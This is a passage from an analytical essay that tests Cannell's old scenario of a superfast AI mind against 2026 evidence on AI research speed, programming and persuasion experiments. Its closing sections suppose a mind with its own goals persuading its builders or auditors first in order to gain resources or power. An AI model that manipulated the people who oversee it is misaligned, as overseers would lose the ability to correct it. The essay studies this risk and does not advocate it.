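| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading labs | Similar to today's leading labs | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. They experience 50 subjective years in one calendar year, so in each subjective year the company's 10 million chips do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would do in a calendar year. Cannell describes the same situation with a much larger speedup.

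Greenblatt and Lifland expect that SlowCorp would get badly stuck, and that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match SlowCorp's week of progress. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp. They argue by symmetry that AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slower researchers would be a disaster but faster ones would hardly help has to explain why the turning point is today's human speed.

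One commenter's explanation was that laboratories have adapted to their present ratio of labour to computing. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and would not know how to use them, and it couldn't finish an ordinary training run in a week. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, so one would infer a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. The commenter admitted that such a company is very hard to picture. AutomatedCorp would also have 50 subjective years to adapt to its own shortage of chips.

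Another objection is that many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers may need some tests near full scale, however long they think beforehand. A commenter doubted that any amount of work on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would have led to today's reasoning models. Greenblatt replied that a company short of chips could aim for a smaller final model and run many tests close to that size. He estimated that using a thousandth of the training computation would set the company back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which he thought was bearable for a company moving so quickly.

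If the estimated gain came from speed alone, then by Amdahl's law thinking would have to take up about 92 per cent of research time for a factor of 50 to produce a tenfold gain, and 97 per cent for a twentyfold gain. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, so the share could be lower. But the comparison is based on intuitions about imaginary companies, and it doesn't measure how much of AI research time is spent waiting for chips.

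### Programming in 2026

Cannell expected engineering to be a poor use of a fast mind, yet by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. His forecast was for a mind a million times faster than a human, and the strongest models of 2026 are perhaps 10 to a few hundred times faster, so this does not directly refute him. But it does count against his reasons, because the ways AI agents cope with slow computers would work at any speed. A language model computes nothing while it waits for a program to finish, so the wait takes no subjective time. Its operator can use the hardware for something else in the meantime, and can run many copies on different parts of a project.

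A 2011 commenter asked why the fast mind wouldn't just write its own operating system and compiler. Carlini (2026), in *Building a C Compiler With a Team of Parallel Claudes*, describes asking a team of AI agents to write a compiler and then leaving them mostly unsupervised.

A code-breaking record shows how programming can speed up a slow computation. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he found with Claude's help on 19 September. According to Eisele, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out at roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, adds that the GPUs would otherwise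 have been idle.

This is the kind of heavy computation that Cannell thought a fast mind would have to give up on. Ten days would feel like two years at 75 times human speed and about 27,000 years at a million, but no mind had to wait through them. The programming also shortened the wait by moving the work onto hardware that could do it sooner. In terms of Amdahl's law, engineering can reduce the share of the time that thinking alone cannot speed up. Programmers can often make existing software ten times faster by redesigning it for the machine it runs on, so a fast mind with slow computers would have good reason to start there. Some computations are too large for this to help. Ivezic notes that RSA-2048, the size in common use, is still out of reach for ordinary computers.

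## Would a fast mind turn to persuading people?

Cannell has his fast mind take up writing because he thinks every other kind of work would be too slow. If engineering is worthwhile at any speed of thought, persuasion needs its own justification. That justification depends on the shortest message that Cannell supposes would win over each person.

It is nearly a truism that such a message exists, because if any text would win a person over, one such text must be the shortest. Cannell concedes, though, that there may be people whom no text would win over. Finding the message is harder, because what works depends on facts about the reader that the mind can't get just by thinking for longer. It would have to look them up or learn them from the reader's responses, which arrive at human speed.

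Cannell's plan also assumes that machine-written text can persuade, that tailoring it to the individual makes it much more persuasive, and that a writer who produces enough will find an audience. There is now strong evidence that machine-written text persuades, but much less evidence that tailoring or volume helps a lot.

### People as slow tools

Cannell gives up on compilers because a 30-second wait costs the mind a year. He doesn't do the same calculation for readers, but his conversion rule makes it easy. If someone takes five hours to read a book, the mind waits

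5 × 3,600 seconds × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^10 subjective seconds, or about 570 years.

By this measure, people are 600 times slower than the compiler, so impatience counts against persuasion far more than against programming.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that billions of people read in parallel and then act on their own. This strengthens the argument considerably, because the mind waits for all its readers at once. With seven billion readers, the 570 years come to less than three subjective seconds per reader. Readers can also use money, laboratories and their hands to do things that a compiler can't.

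But they would all have to read the same book, because writing a different one for each person, at one book per subjective year, would take 7,000 calendar years. The mind could write individual letters quickly enough, but the recipients would still act at human speed, and each correction of a misunderstanding would take another round of reading. Cannell's precedent, the rise of Islam, took about 40 years from the first revelations to the conquest of Persia, which is 40 million subjective years for a mind at full speed. Persuasion therefore suits a plan that the mind can start and leave alone, but it is a poor substitute for engineering when each step depends on the result of the last.

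The premise also makes speed less important. Reaching billions of people takes throughput, and many copies running at human speed can provide that as well as one fast mind can.

### How well machines persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination they tested would move it by 15.9 points.

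Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. This is a problem for Cannell's scenario, in which the mind writes books and letters, though a book might persuade better than 200 words and the experiments didn't test one. If the mind chose conversation instead, each nine-minute chat would last 17 subjective years, and it would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

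Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

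| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in a later experiment, where AI did slightly better than in the first. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded AI's average. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

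Speed seems to have been part of the reason. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37, and across all conditions the number of these claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

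Cannell was therefore right that a persuader can benefit from writing faster than a human, but reading speed soon limits the gain. At an ordinary 240 words per minute, 294 words take more than a minute to read, and the reader doesn't benefit if the machine wrote them in a microsecond rather than a second. A much faster mind could still use the time to think of better replies. The only hint of how much that might help comes from the coaching. The debaters spent eight hours studying the AI's methods and their own past conversations, and improved by one point, which could have been chance. This is weak evidence, because eight hours is very little next to the subjective years available to the fast mind Cannell describes.

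Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. So one message is unlikely to keep people committed to a plan that takes years. Repeated conversations might, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

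### Tailoring the message

Cannell's "shortest message" is different for every reader, so it matters how much tailoring adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models information about the person they were talking to, including that person's initial opinion and reasons for it. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Other changes had much larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, and telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But many of the claims were wrong, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

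The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent also received personal information about them. According to the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7 per cent higher with GPT-4 using this information than with a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was 21.3 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Human debaters showed no detectable gain from having the information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the version published in 2025 had 900 participants and found an increase of 81.2 per cent. Starting from even odds, that increase gives a success rate of 64.4 per cent.

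The two results are hard to compare, because one is in points of opinion and the other in odds, but the larger experiments should carry more weight. The preprint's estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 26 to 161 per cent, while the larger experiments put the average gain from personalisation between 0.22 and 0.64 points. Later work has not settled whether personalisation helps. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a mind that misjudged its readers would have done better with generic appeals.

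All these experiments used a modest amount of information about each person. The fast mind Cannell describes could read everything someone had published and think about it for subjective years, and nobody has tested tailoring of that kind. A perfectly tailored message could work far better than anything measured so far. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that most of a machine's persuasive power comes from tailoring.

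### Finding an audience

Someone who reads for an hour a day would need 37 years to read the books that the mind writes in one day. Writing faster doesn't increase the limited attention that readers have.

The experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. In the 2026 policy experiments, half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, which is a long time to discuss politics with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than quality. One commenter under Cannell's post said that memes (ideas that spread from person to person) had been hacking their way into minds for a long time, and expected them to get better at it. The mind's books would have to compete with religions, ideologies and advertisements that already hold people's attention.

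Covert influence campaigns offer some evidence of how people respond to AI-written persuasion when they aren't paid to read it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI banned in October. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments, which got relatively few likes, views or replies. They also used it to polish articles under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, including one outlet with almost two million Facebook followers. Some of the Russian campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

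The successes depended on institutions that already had readers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. It adds that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the Russian operators' work. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in some of them they took credit for events they had not caused.

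This evidence is limited because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it caught, and the people running them were not superhuman writers. But easily produced text alone did not win them an audience, and Cannell gives no reason why a million times as much would.

### Whom the mind would want to persuade

Another commenter doubted that the mind's influence could surprise anyone, because nobody would connect 10^14 memristors in imitation of a brain without a clear purpose. The builders would know they were making something potentially far more powerful than themselves, and would expect to work with it, give it instructions or take instructions from it. On this view, Cannell leaves out the most important relationship in the story, the one between the mind and its builders.

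The objection is right about the builders' intentions, but those intentions don't protect them from being persuaded. People who expect wisdom from a machine are likely to be its most receptive readers, and the machine already has their attention because reading its output is their job. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the people responsible for auditing them. Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's protein designer likewise needed to influence only a few people.

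A third commenter asked whether the mind shared its builders' goals. If it didn't, it would presumably have to win them over first, perhaps by writing a book for each member of the team. After that, it might have little to gain from the rest of humanity, since it could use the team's budget to work on better memristors, parallel software and chip manufacturing. Cannell doesn't say what the mind wants, so his post leaves open whether it would try to persuade the public. It would have reason to address billions of people if its aims required political power or the consent of whole populations, but if it mainly wanted more computing power, it could do better with a few dozen engineers and a large budget.

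### Cannell's own verdict

About twelve years after the post, Cannell judged that the story had largely got one aspect of AGI right, and for the right reasons: AGI's early economic advantage would be in generating text and in related fields, and "perhaps the greatest early risk is via human influence".

Cannell was right about text, since the first AI systems to do a wide range of intellectual work were language models. His reasons have held up less well. In the post, the mind writes because its slow computers leave it little else to do, whereas language models do so because people trained them on text, and they also turned out to be good at programming.

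The case for influence as an early risk is stronger than it was in 2011, because AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds. These experiments don't show whether it is the greatest early risk, since they don't compare it with any other. The attention problem may also be smaller than the failed social media comments suggest. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These people come with their own questions, and return often enough that a fading effect could be renewed. That would give AI a large audience even if no mind ran a million times faster than a human one.
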